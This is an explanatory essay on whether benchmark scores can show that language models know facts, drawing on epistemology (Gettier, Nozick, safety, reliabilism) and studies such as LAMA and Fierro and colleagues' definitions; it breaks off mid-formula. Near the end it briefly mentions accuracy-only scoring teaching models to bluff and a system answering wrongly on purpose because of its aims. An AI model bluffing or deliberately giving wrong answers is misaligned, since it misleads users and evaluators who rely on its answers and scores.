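# Can behavioural benchmarks tell knowledge from reliably correct output in language models?

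## What separates knowing something from reliably giving the right answer?

Researchers usually test what a language model, a computer program that produces text, has learned about the world by asking it questions and counting the right answers. They call a fixed set of such tasks, scored on the outputs alone, a behavioural benchmark. A high score doesn't by itself show that the model knows what it gets right, because it is possible to be right without knowing, as when a student guesses correctly in an exam. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, has several competing accounts of what is missing in such cases, and what a benchmark could detect depends on which account one accepts.

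A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, developers hide a word in a passage of text (in most current models, always the next word) and have the network assign a probability to every word or word-fragment in its vocabulary. They adjust the weights to make the hidden word more probable, and repeat this across an enormous body of text. This procedure favours likely continuations, which are often but not always true. Developers of chat models then train them on answers that people or programs have rated, which can favour correctness, but only in the output. To test a trained model, benchmark developers turn facts into questions with one accepted answer, give 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, and average the scores. In LAMA, an early benchmark from Petroni and colleagues' *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*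 (2019), the fact that the actor Jean Marais spoke French natively becomes the sentence "The native language of Jean Marais is", with a gap at the end. The model scores 1 if it ranks "French" highest.

### Three routes to one right answer

In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", and point out that very different processes could produce this answer. The model may have no information about Lindgren and have picked, by chance, one of the many country names that fit the sentence. It may have learned to associate Swedish-sounding surnames with Sweden, in which case it would give the same answer for any other Lindgren. This is a habit, meaning a learned response to a surface cue, and it gives right answers only while the cue and the truth go together. Or the model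 may have stored where this particular author was born during training and used that record, but the answer earns one point in all three cases.

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, had made the same point with an imaginary quiz. A contestant correctly gives French as the native language of Jean Marais, and you are impressed until you notice that Jean is a typical French name. You ask about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, and the contestant answers Italian. The score is 50%, but you now doubt that the contestant knew even the first answer. BERT, a widely used language model of the time, gave the same two answers. It also answered Albanian for Orane Demazis and Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, both French-speaking actors.

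When Poerner and colleagues removed the LAMA questions whose names made the answer easy to guess, the score of the smaller version of BERT fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. Most of that drop (6.9 points) came from questions that contain their own answer, such as who makes the Apple Watch. Only 2.1 points came from the names of people, so guessing from surnames explains less of the score than the anecdote suggests. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, completes correctly and that earlier researchers had treated as recall. They judged that 510 of these completions probably relied on similar cues. These models are old and the proportions are weak evidence about current ones, but the distinction between recalling a fact and guessing it from cues does not depend on them.

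### Truth, belief and justification

The traditional analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* states it, has three conditions. A person S knows a claim p if and only if p is true, S believes p, and S is justified in believing p. Truth is there because nobody can know a falsehood. Belief, in the working sense that matters here, is a state that represents the claim as true and guides what its holder says and does. Justification is there to keep out lucky guesses. (Whether a language model has beliefs at all is contested, and researchers have adapted the definitions to suit; for the moment, giving the answer can stand in for believing it.)

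Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that justified true belief is not sufficient for knowledge. In one example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact the company will hire Smith, who also has ten coins in his pocket without realising it. Smith's belief is true and he has strong evidence for it, but he does not know it, because the coins in his own pocket make it true and his evidence was about Jones's. The argument assumes only that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that this justification extends to whatever they correctly deduce from it.

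*The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells a simpler case that Bertrand Russell had described in 1948. Someone looks at a clock that reads noon, and it is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The person had every reason to trust the clock, but their belief is true only by luck. Some philosophers responded to cases like these by demanding a stronger kind of justification. Others looked for a new condition that would rule out luck directly, and most of them dropped justification altogether.

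### Reliable processes

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, argued that standard accounts of justification ignored what causes a belief. In one of his examples, Nelson believes a complex mathematical truth. Because the truth is a necessary one, nobody who believes it could be wrong, but Nelson reached it through confused reasoning and so isn't justified in believing it. Under Goldman's theory, reliabilism, a belief is justified when the process that produced or sustains it mostly yields true beliefs, as perception, memory and sound reasoning do. Wishful thinking and guesswork don't justify beliefs because they so often lead to false ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) notes that the required share of true beliefs is vague, but it is well above half and need not be 100%. A belief reached by inference is justified only if its premises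 are also justified and the reasoning tends to lead from true premises to true conclusions.

The simplest reliabilist theory of knowledge counts a true belief as knowledge when a reliable process produced it. Goldman left open whether the believer can state any reasons for the belief or even realises that it is justified. Reliabilism therefore comes closer than any rival theory to equating knowledge with a rate of right answers, which is what benchmarks measure.

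Measuring reliability requires choosing which process to rate, and the same answer can fit several descriptions. BERT's answer about Jean Marais can be described as reading a native language off a person's name, off a typically French first name, or off the name of a French-speaking actor. The success rate is probably higher for the second description than for the first, and perhaps much lower for the third, since BERT went wrong on Ceccaldi, Demazis and Lopez. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it has no agreed solution. Benchmark builders settle it by stipulation, since the score is the success rate over whatever questions they happened to include.

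A second difficulty would remain even if everyone agreed on the process. In 1980, Laurence BonJour imagined a man named Norman who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or his having one. One day his clairvoyance produces the belief that the President is in New York, with no image or feeling attached. BonJour judged that Norman has no justification for the belief, and many philosophers agree. In Keith Lehrer's 1990 version, a surgeon has implanted a device in the brain of a Mr Truetemp without his knowledge. The device measures the temperature and causes him to have accurate beliefs about it. Truetemp has no idea why these thoughts occur to him, but he would answer every question on a temperature benchmark correctly.

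One reliabilist reply, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is approved-list reliabilism, a theory of how people come to call beliefs justified. People keep mental lists of processes with good and bad track records, and they judge a new case by its resemblance to the processes on those lists. Clairvoyance resembles telepathy and other disreputable powers, so they judge Norman's belief unjustified, even though in the story his power is reliable. This explains the intuition well, but it makes the verdict depend on the lists of whoever is judging, so people in a society used to clairvoyants would call Norman's belief justified.

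Jack Lyons instead adds the condition that a belief not based on inference must come from a system that developed through both learning and innate constraints, as human eyesight did. Readers tend to imagine that Norman gained his power recently, through an accident or surgery, in which case it would not meet this condition. This reply preserves the intuition about Norman by making the system's history matter, and that history can't be learned from a list of its answers. A reliabilist can also require that no other reliable process available to Norman would have undermined his belief, since a sensible person with an unexplained conviction about the President's whereabouts would check it.

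A lottery is a more familiar example for anyone who finds the clairvoyant too strange to judge. Suzy believes, purely from the odds, that her ticket will lose, and she is right. The same reasoning would be right for nearly every ticket ever sold. Yet people commonly deny that she knows her ticket will lose, at least until she hears the result. The surname habit is more like Suzy's belief than Norman's. It relies on a real regularity and is usually right, but it uses no evidence specific to the individual case.

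### Tracking the truth

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a chapter abridged from his book of 1981, proposed a way to state what such contact would consist in. He kept truth and belief and replaced justification with two conditionals:

- If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
- If p were true, S would believe that p.

A belief that meets both conditions tracks the truth. The conditionals cover only situations close to the actual one, so to evaluate "if p were not true", we consider the most similar situations in which p is false and ask what S believes in them. The belief based on the stopped clock fails the first conditional, because the person looking at the clock would still have believed it was noon if it had been ten past twelve. The second conditional, which philosophers call adherence, excludes cases that satisfy the first. In one of Nozick's examples, newspapers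 report a dictator's death and then falsely deny it. A single citizen misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. He would have given up his belief, like everyone else, if he had seen them, so it is too fragile to count as knowledge.

The two conditions distinguish the routes to "Sweden". A guess fails adherence, because a trivial change in circumstances would have produced another country. The surname habit passes adherence, because the same name keeps producing the same answer. But it fails the first condition, because if Lindgren's mother had given birth in Copenhagen, the child would still have had a Swedish surname and the model would still have answered "Sweden". A stored record can pass both. If Lindgren had been born in Denmark, reference works would presumably have listed Denmark, the training text would have repeated it, and the network would have stored that instead. The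 model's answer depends on the fact through other people's writing, as most human knowledge of birthplaces does.

Philosophers came to call the first conditional the sensitivity condition, but people who test language models use "sensitive" for something close to the opposite. They call a model sensitive when changing only the phrasing or format of a question changes its answer, as when it completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" and "Astrid Lindgren is originally from" with "Norway". To avoid confusion, this report uses "truth-sensitivity" for the first property, which a knower should have, and "wording dependence" for the second, which is a defect.

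A model can give the same answer across different wordings of a question without that answer being sensitive to the truth. Saynova and colleagues asked three models about invented people, so there were no true answers and no training text could have contained facts about them. For each model, they still found more than 8,000 answers that ranked among the top three in at least five paraphrases of the question.

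Nozick's first conditional needs a repair even when applied to people. A grandmother sees her visiting grandson and knows that he is well. Had he been ill, he would have stayed at home and the family would have told her he was fine, so she would still have believed it. She fails the condition, yet plainly she knows. Nozick therefore held the method fixed. The revised condition requires that, if p were false and she used the same method, she would not believe p by that method. She meets it because her method was looking at the boy, not listening to the family, and looking would have shown her that he was ill.

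A language model can easily be in the grandmother's position. Suppose it has stored Lindgren's birthplace, but its surname habit would have supplied "Sweden" if that record had been missing. With the method fixed, the answer tracks the truth if the record produced it, but not if the habit did, even though the model still has the record. The answer is the same either way, so anyone who applies the condition needs to find out which route produced it.

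### Safety, and the case of arithmetic

On Nozick's account, which requires truth-sensitivity, a person can know one thing, know that it entails another, and still not know the second. For example, you do not know that you are not a handless brain in a vat, fed with false experiences, because if you were one, the experiences would be just as convincing and you would still believe you were not. But you do know that you have hands, which entails that you are not a handless brain in a vat. Nozick accepted this consequence, but many philosophers found it unacceptable.

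Ernest Sosa's 1999 alternative, safety, reverses the conditional: if S were to believe p, p would be true. This means the belief could not easily have been wrong, given how S formed it. Truth-sensitivity depends on the nearest situation in which p is false, however remote, while safety depends only on situations close to the actual one. The vat scenario is remote, so under safety you can know that you are not in it. The belief based on the stopped clock still fails, because the person could easily have looked a few minutes earlier or later and formed a false belief.

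Whether the surname habit produces safe beliefs depends on which errors count. Sosa's formula concerns a single proposition. If there is no close situation in which Lindgren was born outside Sweden, then "Sweden" is safe even when it comes from the sound of the name. Duncan Pritchard and, in some formulations, Timothy Williamson also count false beliefs about other matters that the same method could easily have produced. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this wider test with Pat, who pulls cards out of a hat and believes whatever is written on them. Pat's first card reads that oranges are fruits, but the belief is unsafe because the next card reads that America is a province of Australia. On the wider test, the error about Daniel Ceccaldi counts against the answer about Jean Marais, and most people react to the quiz the same way.

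Arithmetic makes the wider reading indispensable. Since 42 × 17 = 714 is true in every possible situation, there is no situation in which to ask what a person would have believed had it been false. On the usual logic of such conditionals, truth-sensitivity therefore holds trivially, both for a mathematician and for someone repeating the answer by rote. Nozick conceded that it could not serve as a condition on knowledge of necessary truths. Sosa's formula becomes trivial as well, because anyone who believes that 42 × 17 = 714, for whatever reason, believes something true in every situation. Adherence still excludes a person who would have dropped the belief at the slightest disturbance, but it does not exclude Nelson if his confusion is stubborn enough.

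Even when a belief could not have been false, the method that produced it could have led to a false belief in a different proposition. Suppose someone who cannot do either calculation tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40, and the coin picks the first, which is true. The person does not know the product, because the same method could just as easily have led to the false belief about the division. The corresponding check for a language model is to change the problem to 43 × 17 or 42 × 19 and see whether the model still answers correctly.

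Failure on neighbouring products is informative, but it doesn't settle whether the model knew the original answer. A model that answers 714 for 17 × 42 because that calculation occurred often in its training text may get nearby products wrong, which shows that it was not calculating. But a child who has learned by rote that 7 × 8 = 56 knows it, even if the child can't multiply 43 by 17. Wrong answers nearby count against the model if its method is described as "multiplying", but may not if it is described as "repeating products that a trustworthy text has supplied". A machine that looked up every product in a table would pass on either description. The answer 714 is the same whichever method produced it, so this is the generality problem again, in which the verdict on reliability depends on how the method is described.

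## On which accounts of knowledge can a language model know anything?

Suppose a user asks where Astrid Lindgren was born and a model answers "Sweden". A reliabilist would ask how often the process behind that answer gets birthplaces right, while Nozick would have asked what the model would say if she had been born in Denmark. These questions need different tests, so a researcher has to choose an account of knowledge before designing a test for it. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) restated five philosophical definitions of knowledge to apply to language models and asked how a researcher could check each one.

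### Five definitions and their tests

The philosopher Crispin Sartwell argued in 1992 that knowledge is merely true belief. This sounds as if it would let in lucky guesses, but Sartwell denied that a guess is a belief, because a belief always belongs to a system of related beliefs. Fierro and colleagues turn this into a strict requirement. In their ordinary sense, a model believes p when it gives p high confidence compared with the alternatives, such as "Berlin" rather than "Hamburg" for the capital of Germany. Knowledge requires a stronger kind of belief, which the model has only if:

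- it believes p;
- it believes every proposition that follows from p;
- it believes nothing that implies that p is false.

A researcher tests this by measuring the model's confidence in p, in the consequences of p, and in statements that contradict p. No person meets the requirement as written, since nobody believes every theorem that follows from the axioms of arithmetic. A researcher can only sample the consequences, so the test is more lenient than the definition and probably more sensible.

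J.L. Austin offers a looser version, in which knowing something means being able to make correct and relevant assertions about it. On this predictive definition, the model must be right about p and probably right about relevant matters that follow from p. Fierro and colleagues suggest 95% as a possible threshold. The test is the same as for Sartwell's definition, except that it covers only relevant consequences and tolerates some errors. Someone still has to decide which consequences are relevant, and the answer might differ between a zoology exam and a pub quiz.

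Justified true belief requires grounds instead of coherence. Fierro and colleagues count a model's true belief that p as justified if the model can provide a rationale for it, possibly after the fact. They propose either tracing the answer to training text that states p unambiguously or checking a chain of reasoning that leads to p from established facts.

Linda Zagzebski's definition of knowledge requires the belief to come from intellectual virtue, which means aiming at the truth and reaching it for that reason. She imagines a judge who follows an impeccable procedure and convicts the wrong man, after which someone secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer. The right person is now serving the sentence, but not because of anything the judge did well. Under this definition, a language model knows something only if truthfulness alone motivates the cause of its belief. Fierro and colleagues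 concede that nobody yet knows how to test for this. They suggest tracing an answer to reliable training text and then using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's internal activations, to check whether the model distinguishes reliable from unreliable text.

The remaining definition draws on Timothy Williamson, who treats knowledge as basic and explains belief in terms of it. In Fierro and colleagues' version, a model knows p if p is in its "knowledge bank". If the bank contains everything the model outputs, then the model knows whatever it asserts, including falsehoods. Williamson can't have meant this, since he holds that nobody can know a falsehood. Fierro and colleagues advise researchers to use other definitions.

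Most published research does not fully test whether a model meets any of these definitions. It follows the LAMA benchmark and counts one correctly filled blank as knowledge. This standard requires true belief but not the coherence that Sartwell relied on to exclude guesses.

### Does Llama know that platypuses are mammals?

Fierro and colleagues tested their definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, as mammals do. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and, when asked separately, that mammals don't. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model does not meet Sartwell's definition.

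The model counts as having a justified true belief. When Fierro and colleagues asked for a step-by-step explanation, the model produced a definition of mammals as warm-blooded animals that have fur and produce milk, followed by statements that platypuses fit this definition but lay eggs, and the conclusion that they belong to a special group of mammals called monotremes. The researchers judged the intermediate steps correct and counted the explanation as a justification. The model also meets the predictive definition, because the belief that mammals don't lay eggs is right about nearly all mammals and so leads to few mistakes.

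The failure is less clear than it looks, because "Mammals do not lay eggs" can be a generalisation that allows exceptions, like "birds fly". A zoologist who knows that monotremes lay eggs might say it without contradicting herself. The model's explanation fits this reading because it describes monotremes as mammals that lay eggs.

The justification is doubtful too. When the researchers asked what a mammal is, the model listed live birth, "rather than laying eggs", among the key characteristics. But when it explained why platypuses are mammals, its definition didn't include live birth. If the model changes its premises to suit the conclusion, it may not have reached the conclusion from them.

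Fierro and colleagues offer this example as an illustration, and one example from a small 2024 model is no evidence about what current models know. But the definitions would conflict for any system that gave these answers. It would count as knowing that platypuses are mammals under two of them but not under a third, even if everyone agreed on how it behaves.

### The missing conditions

None of the five definitions includes truth-sensitivity or safety. This is odd, because Fierro and colleagues cite Nozick's *Knowledge and Scepticism* for justified true belief, and in that work Nozick replaces justification with two tracking conditionals. They also describe Gettier's 1963 paper as a challenge to Nozick's definition, although Nozick published his account 18 years later and meant it to handle cases like Gettier's.

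Asking a model what follows from its answer doesn't reveal where the answer came from. A model that guesses Lindgren's birthplace from the sound of her surname will also say that she was born in Europe, and in a country whose capital is Stockholm. All of this is true and consistent, so the model could pass the tests for both Sartwell's definition and the predictive one. If a researcher asks for a rationale, the model can probably supply a plausible one.

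Zagzebski's definition concerns the cause of the answer. Fierro and colleagues point to researchers who have begun to test it by discarding facts that a model still gets right without using critical parts of the question. This would detect a model that ignores the name in the question and picks a likely country, but not one that guesses from the name, since that model does use the critical part.

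### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, recruited mainly through mailing lists and research groups. About half were philosophers and 36% computer scientists. The survey described an imaginary discovery that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet* and asked respondents to rate their agreement with a statement of each definition.

Zagzebski's definition had the most support, with 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreeing. Justified true belief also attracted 57% of the computer scientists, but only 47% of the philosophers. The groups divided over true belief, which 52% of computer scientists accepted and 49% of philosophers rejected. The survey statement omitted Sartwell's demand for coherence, which may explain some of the resistance. Sixty percent of philosophers rejected the predictive definition, although it is the closest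 to how researchers evaluate models. Benchmark scores are therefore least informative about whether a model meets the definitions that respondents liked best.

Asked whether language models have knowledge now, 54% of philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. There were only about 38 computer scientists, so that difference is about one person. Both groups were more favourable when asked whether models could have knowledge in theory. Among philosophers, 24% said yes and 33% no, while among computer scientists 55% said yes and 21% no. Many of the others were undecided, found the question too unclear to answer, or thought there was no fact of the matter.

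Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists surveyed denied that non-human entities can know things, though some of the others may have been thinking of animals. The survey was small, its respondents were volunteers, and they answered in 2024, so the percentages are a rough guide at best. Still, they suggest that most of the disagreement is about what knowledge requires or what language models are like, not about whether a knower has to be human.

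### Knowledge as an ability

The definitions so far all concern a single proposition, such as "platypuses are mammals". Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, start instead from what a system can do. They grant language models "instrumental knowledge", defined by a set of abilities, and contrast it with the "worldly" knowledge that people ordinarily have.

The philosopher L.A. Paul developed the distinction between instrumental and worldly knowledge in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in January 2026. On her account, a model has instrumental knowledge if it can use next-word prediction reliably and flexibly, but it has worldly knowledge only if it has internal states that represent the world. A model that is good at answering questions about rivers and at summarising and translating articles about them could therefore have instrumental knowledge, but we might still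 not know whether anything inside it represents a river.

Paul does not extend instrumental knowledge to thermostats. A thermostat is reliable, but it has one response to one quantity, and no one can give it a new task by describing the task. A language model applies the same predictive skill to many tasks, including some that its developers never planned for. The flexibility requirement thus excludes simple devices without requiring consciousness or an inner picture of the world. However, Paul's two conditions leave open how many tasks are enough.

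Instrumental knowledge also doesn't require counterfactual reasoning, the ability to work out what would be true if the facts were different. A system only has to predict well across actual tasks. To reason about a river that had been dammed further upstream, a system would seem to need a representation of the river that it could alter, and such a representation is part of worldly knowledge.

A system can be truth-sensitive without grasping counterfactuals. A thermostat is truth-sensitive about temperature, but it grasps nothing and has no instrumental knowledge. The surname habit could be part of a skill that counts as instrumental knowledge even though it is not truth-sensitive. A researcher who finds that a model is reliable across many tasks has therefore tested Paul's condition for instrumental knowledge, but not Nozick's truth-sensitivity condition.

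Piccinini and Hetherington, writing in *Synthese*, also analyse knowledge as an ability, but a more demanding one. On their view, knowing that P is knowing how to represent the fact that P, ground that representation in the fact, store traces of it and use it to guide action when needed. Their account concerns organisms whose nervous systems build internal models of their surroundings. Applied to language models, the grounding requirement would rule out the surname habit, because the answer comes from a name and not from anything connected to the author's birth. A stored record might meet the requirement, if a chain of other people's writing can connect a representation to a fact.

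### Tools and agents

The psychologist Mariel Goddu and the philosophers Alva Noë and Evan Thompson reject the whole approach. In their reply to Yildirim and Paul, *LLMs don't know anything* (2024), they argue that a map does not know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. People need knowledge to make and use them, but the objects have none. Goddu and colleagues argue that language models, like maps and abacuses, are models in the sense of tools. A tool has no tasks of its own, and its output is true or relevant only by the standards of the people using it.

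Goddu and colleagues also object to the term "instrumental knowledge", because psychologists already use it for what an animal learns about the effects of its own actions, as when a rat discovers that pressing a lever produces food. This knowledge tells the animal how to change what happens, which predicting the next item in a sequence does not. Someone who sees lights on a wall repeatedly go green, yellow, red can soon predict the next colour, but may have no idea that a traffic light outside is producing the pattern, or what would stop it. Goddu and colleagues claim that no amount of prediction from observations can supply the notion of making something happen. They cite evidence from developmental psychology that people acquire this notion from their own and others' goal-directed actions.

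The traffic-light example shows that a system can predict events without understanding their causes, but it doesn't show that a system trained on prediction can never acquire causal knowledge. Text contains much more than sequences of lights. It includes descriptions of traffic lights, repair manuals, and reports of what happened when somebody cut the power. People get most of their causal knowledge this way too. For example, most people who know that smoking causes cancer haven't tested it themselves. Goddu and colleagues could reply that readers understand such reports only because they have acted in the world themselves. That is a substantial claim about how people develop the concept of a cause, but the evidence they cite is about children, and a different kind of system might acquire the concept differently.

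Yildirim and Paul can use their definition to answer the complaint about the word "instrumental". They are introducing a kind of knowledge that consists of certain abilities, and whether a model has those abilities doesn't depend on how psychologists use the word to describe learning in rats. The definition also doesn't require the tasks to be the system's own. But it helps them less with worldly knowledge. According to Goddu and colleagues, Yildirim and Paul treat appropriate outputs as evidence that a model has inferred the structure of a task, and suggest that this structure may reflect causes in the real world. Yildirim and Paul say that this takes "a leap of faith".

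The dispute about tools has also changed since 2024, because developers now routinely train models by having them take actions, such as running a program, and rewarding good results. This training is closer to the rat and the lever than text prediction is. But the developer still chooses the reward, so it would not satisfy Goddu and colleagues if their objection is about whose purposes the actions serve. In that case, no improvement in a model's performance could count against their view, because they never based it on performance.

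### Libraries and librarians

If a language model is a tool for passing on what people have written, a library may be a better comparison than an abacus. The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models a "cultural technology", like libraries and the printing press. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism. Librarians have knowledge and beliefs, but a library contains knowledge only in the sense that its books record what people knew.

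Language models often produce sentences that nobody has written before, which no library does. Lederman and Mahowald first defend bibliotechnism against this objection. They begin with an n-gram model, a simple text generator that chooses each word according to how often it followed the previous few words in existing text. It can produce a new sentence, but the sentence gets its meaning from the human sentences that supplied the statistics. They argue that the same may be true of modern models.

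Lederman and Mahowald find new reference harder for bibliotechnism to explain. Suppose that a model helping to plan a garden names one of the flower beds "Juniper Corner" and keeps using the name. No human writer ever used that name for that bed, so it is unclear whose earlier use could have given it its meaning. They think a defender of bibliotechnism can account for such cases only by making the theory so complicated that it loses its appeal, and that the hypothesis that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions explains the behaviour more simply and predicts it better.

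Whether that is a reason to accept the hypothesis depends on what beliefs are. According to interpretationism, a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. On this view, the garden example is evidence that language models have beliefs, and Lederman and Mahowald argue that even readers with only some confidence in interpretationism should give it some weight. Someone who thinks that beliefs require a particular kind of inner state can accept that talk of beliefs is useful but deny that it is literally true. Even an interpretationist would need more than this example to conclude that language models have knowledge.

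Paul objects that interpretationism is too coarse. The same beliefs might best explain the behaviour of two systems, one that represents rivers and one that only has a reliable way of continuing sentences about them. An interpretationist has to credit both with the same beliefs, and so loses the distinction between worldly and instrumental knowledge. Interpretationists may accept this result, since they will say that if no behaviour in any situation would distinguish the systems, there is nothing more to discover about what the systems believe.

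*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a more cautious position on similar grounds. It examines two strategies for debunking claims that language models have minds and finds neither decisive. People already explain what these models do in terms of what the models know and want, and the paper treats this habit as a reason to ascribe such states to them, though further evidence could defeat that reason. The paper limits the argument to states that we can understand in undemanding terms, which it says include knowledge and belief, and advises greater caution about consciousness. Anyone who accepts this can fairly easily answer whether models know anything at all, but will find it hard to say which things they know.

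### Reliability without reasons

Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that language models approximate the kind of justification reliabilists describe, because they reliably pass on information that people have already established. In his view, they do not have reflective justification, which requires access to good reasons for a belief. A person with reflective knowledge understands why a claim counts as true or, failing that, consistently checks whether its source is trustworthy. Hila also holds that such a person has a duty to apply these standards in their own field.

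He thinks that only reflective justification produces knowledge, so he concludes that language models, like textbooks, transmit knowledge without producing any. He worries mainly that people who accept the models' reliable answers without understanding them will end up with less justification for their own beliefs.

The standard is demanding. A three-year-old knows that the dog is in the garden without having considered whether to trust eyesight, and a reliabilist will say this shows that knowledge doesn't require reflection. Hila's concession to reliabilism also needs a limit, because a model may be reliable about capital cities but unreliable about minor actors.

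It is also hard to show that a model lacks reflective justification. Language models readily give reasons for their answers and can comment on the quality of a source. But this doesn't show that they have reflective justification, because a model can give good reasons that played no part in its original answer, as in the platypus example. People do this too, but a defender of reflective knowledge can say that people lack reflective knowledge in those cases.

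### What would count as a decisive test

The accounts differ in how much of the evidence they require could come from a model's answers.

| Account | What would show that the model knows p | Could its answers show this? |
|---|---|---|
| Sartwell's true belief | Confidence in p and its consequences, and in nothing that contradicts p | Yes, for a sample of the consequences |
| Austin's predictive definition | Mostly correct answers on relevant matters that follow from p | Yes, once someone decides what is relevant |
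| Simple reliabilism | A high success rate for the process that produced the answer | Only if they also reveal which process it was |
| Truth-sensitivity | A different answer from the same method if p had been false | In part, by changing the facts |
| Safety, on the wider reading | No errors in close cases where the model uses the same method | In part, by asking about those cases |
| Zagzebski's virtue | An answer that is right because the model was aiming at the truth | No, this needs evidence about training and internal processes |
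| Reflective justification | Good reasons on which the answer actually rests | They show the reasons, but not whether the answer rests on them |
| Paul's instrumental knowledge | Reliable success across many different tasks | Yes |
| Paul's worldly knowledge | Internal states that represent the relevant part of the world | Only indirectly |
| Interpretationism, for belief only | A belief in p as part of the best explanation of the model's behaviour | Yes, if they cover enough situations |
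| Goddu, Noë and Thompson | That the system is an agent with tasks of its own | No |

Truth-sensitivity is harder to test than the table suggests. The most literal test would be to retrain the model from scratch on the text that people would have written if Lindgren had been born in Denmark. Doing this for each fact would be far too expensive for a large model, so researchers usually change a fact in the prompt or alter something inside the trained model. Neither change recreates the situation that Nozick described. If a model answers "Denmark" when its prompt says Lindgren was born there, this shows that it can use information in the prompt, but its original answer of "Sweden" may still have come from her surname.

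## What does a high benchmark score establish?

For most benchmarks, developers report only accuracy, the share of right answers, without retraining a model or changing a fact. A high accuracy shows that the model didn't guess at random throughout the test. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, a model that picked every answer at random would get about 25 right, and its chance of getting 85 is negligible. A model that scores 85% may still be guessing on some of the questions, and examiners have a simple formula for estimating how many.

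### Correcting for guesses

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and always gets those right. On the rest it picks at random from m options, so it gets 1/m of them right. Its accuracy a is then

a = k + (1 − k)/m

and solving for k gives

k = (a − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m).

For an accuracy of 85% on four-option questions, k = (0.85 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.80. The model knows 80 answers out of 100 and has guessed 5 of the other 20 correctly, but the formula doesn't show which five.

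The estimate of k also depends on the assumption that a model without the answer guesses blindly. We can relax this assumption by replacing 1/m with g, the share of unknown answers that the model gets right by whatever means. If the model can always rule out two of the four options, g is 50% and the same score of 85% gives a k of only 70%. If a habit such as guessing nationality from surnames gets 70% of the remaining questions right, k falls to 50%, and if the habit is right 85% of the time, the model may know none of the answers. The formula can also underestimate k, because a model that lacks the answer may do worse than chance when one wrong option is a popular misconception. Examiners can partly test the assumption by checking whether errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, as they would with blind guessing, but they can't work out g from the score.

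More sophisticated scoring models often keep the same assumption. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adapts a formula from item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. It gives the probability of a right answer as

c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−α(θ − β))),

where θ is the ability of the test-taker, β the difficulty of the question, α how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers, and c the success rate of someone with no ability. The fixed share k has become a probability that rises with ability, but Kearns still sets c to 1/m.

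A more direct way to look for cues is to delete the question and show the model only the options. Random guessing would score 25% on average. If the model scores 40%, something in the options is helping it, perhaps because the correct one tends to be longer or more precise. Using 40% for g lowers k from 80% to 75%. This estimate is still rough, because if the options are complete statements and only one is true, a model can use real knowledge to choose it without the question. A model that can exploit the length of an option also may not do so when it has the question.

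### The system that always answers "true"

Accuracy can mislead even more on true-or-false tests. If 90 of 100 statements are true, a system that labels every one "true" scores 90%. Correcting for guessing lowers the score to 80%, which implies that the system knows 80% of the answers, even though it would have labelled any statement "true".

The remedy is to score the true and false statements separately. The hit rate is the share of true statements labelled "true", and the false-alarm rate is the share of false statements labelled "true". This system labels every statement "true", so both rates are 100% and the difference is zero. A system that labels 90% of each group correctly also has an accuracy of 90%, but its hit rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 10%, a difference of 80 points.

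Now take a balanced set, with 50 true statements and 50 false ones, and a system that gets every one wrong. Its accuracy is 0%, its hit rate is 0% and its false-alarm rate is 100%. Anyone who knew this could reverse its answers and have a perfect guide to the set. In the terms of information theory, a balanced yes-or-no question contains one bit of information. The system that is always wrong supplies the whole bit, as does one that is always right, while a coin toss supplies none. (With four options this no longer holds, because a reliably wrong answer eliminates only one of them and supplies about 0.4 of a possible 2 bits.)

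A system would almost never get 100 such questions wrong by chance. Something in it must be responding to the truth of the statements, or to a feature that correlates with truth in this set, even though it answers wrongly, which may be because of its aims. So a very low score isn't good evidence of ignorance. The difference between hits and false alarms is better evidence of discrimination than accuracy is, but it doesn't show which feature the system is using. A system that judged claims about birthplaces by the sound of the surname would also have more hits than false alarms.

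### Paying for wrong answers

Benchmarks that report only accuracy give the same zero for "I don't know" as for a mistake. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this teaches models to bluff, and they propose a different way of scoring. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is some stated threshold. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

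p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

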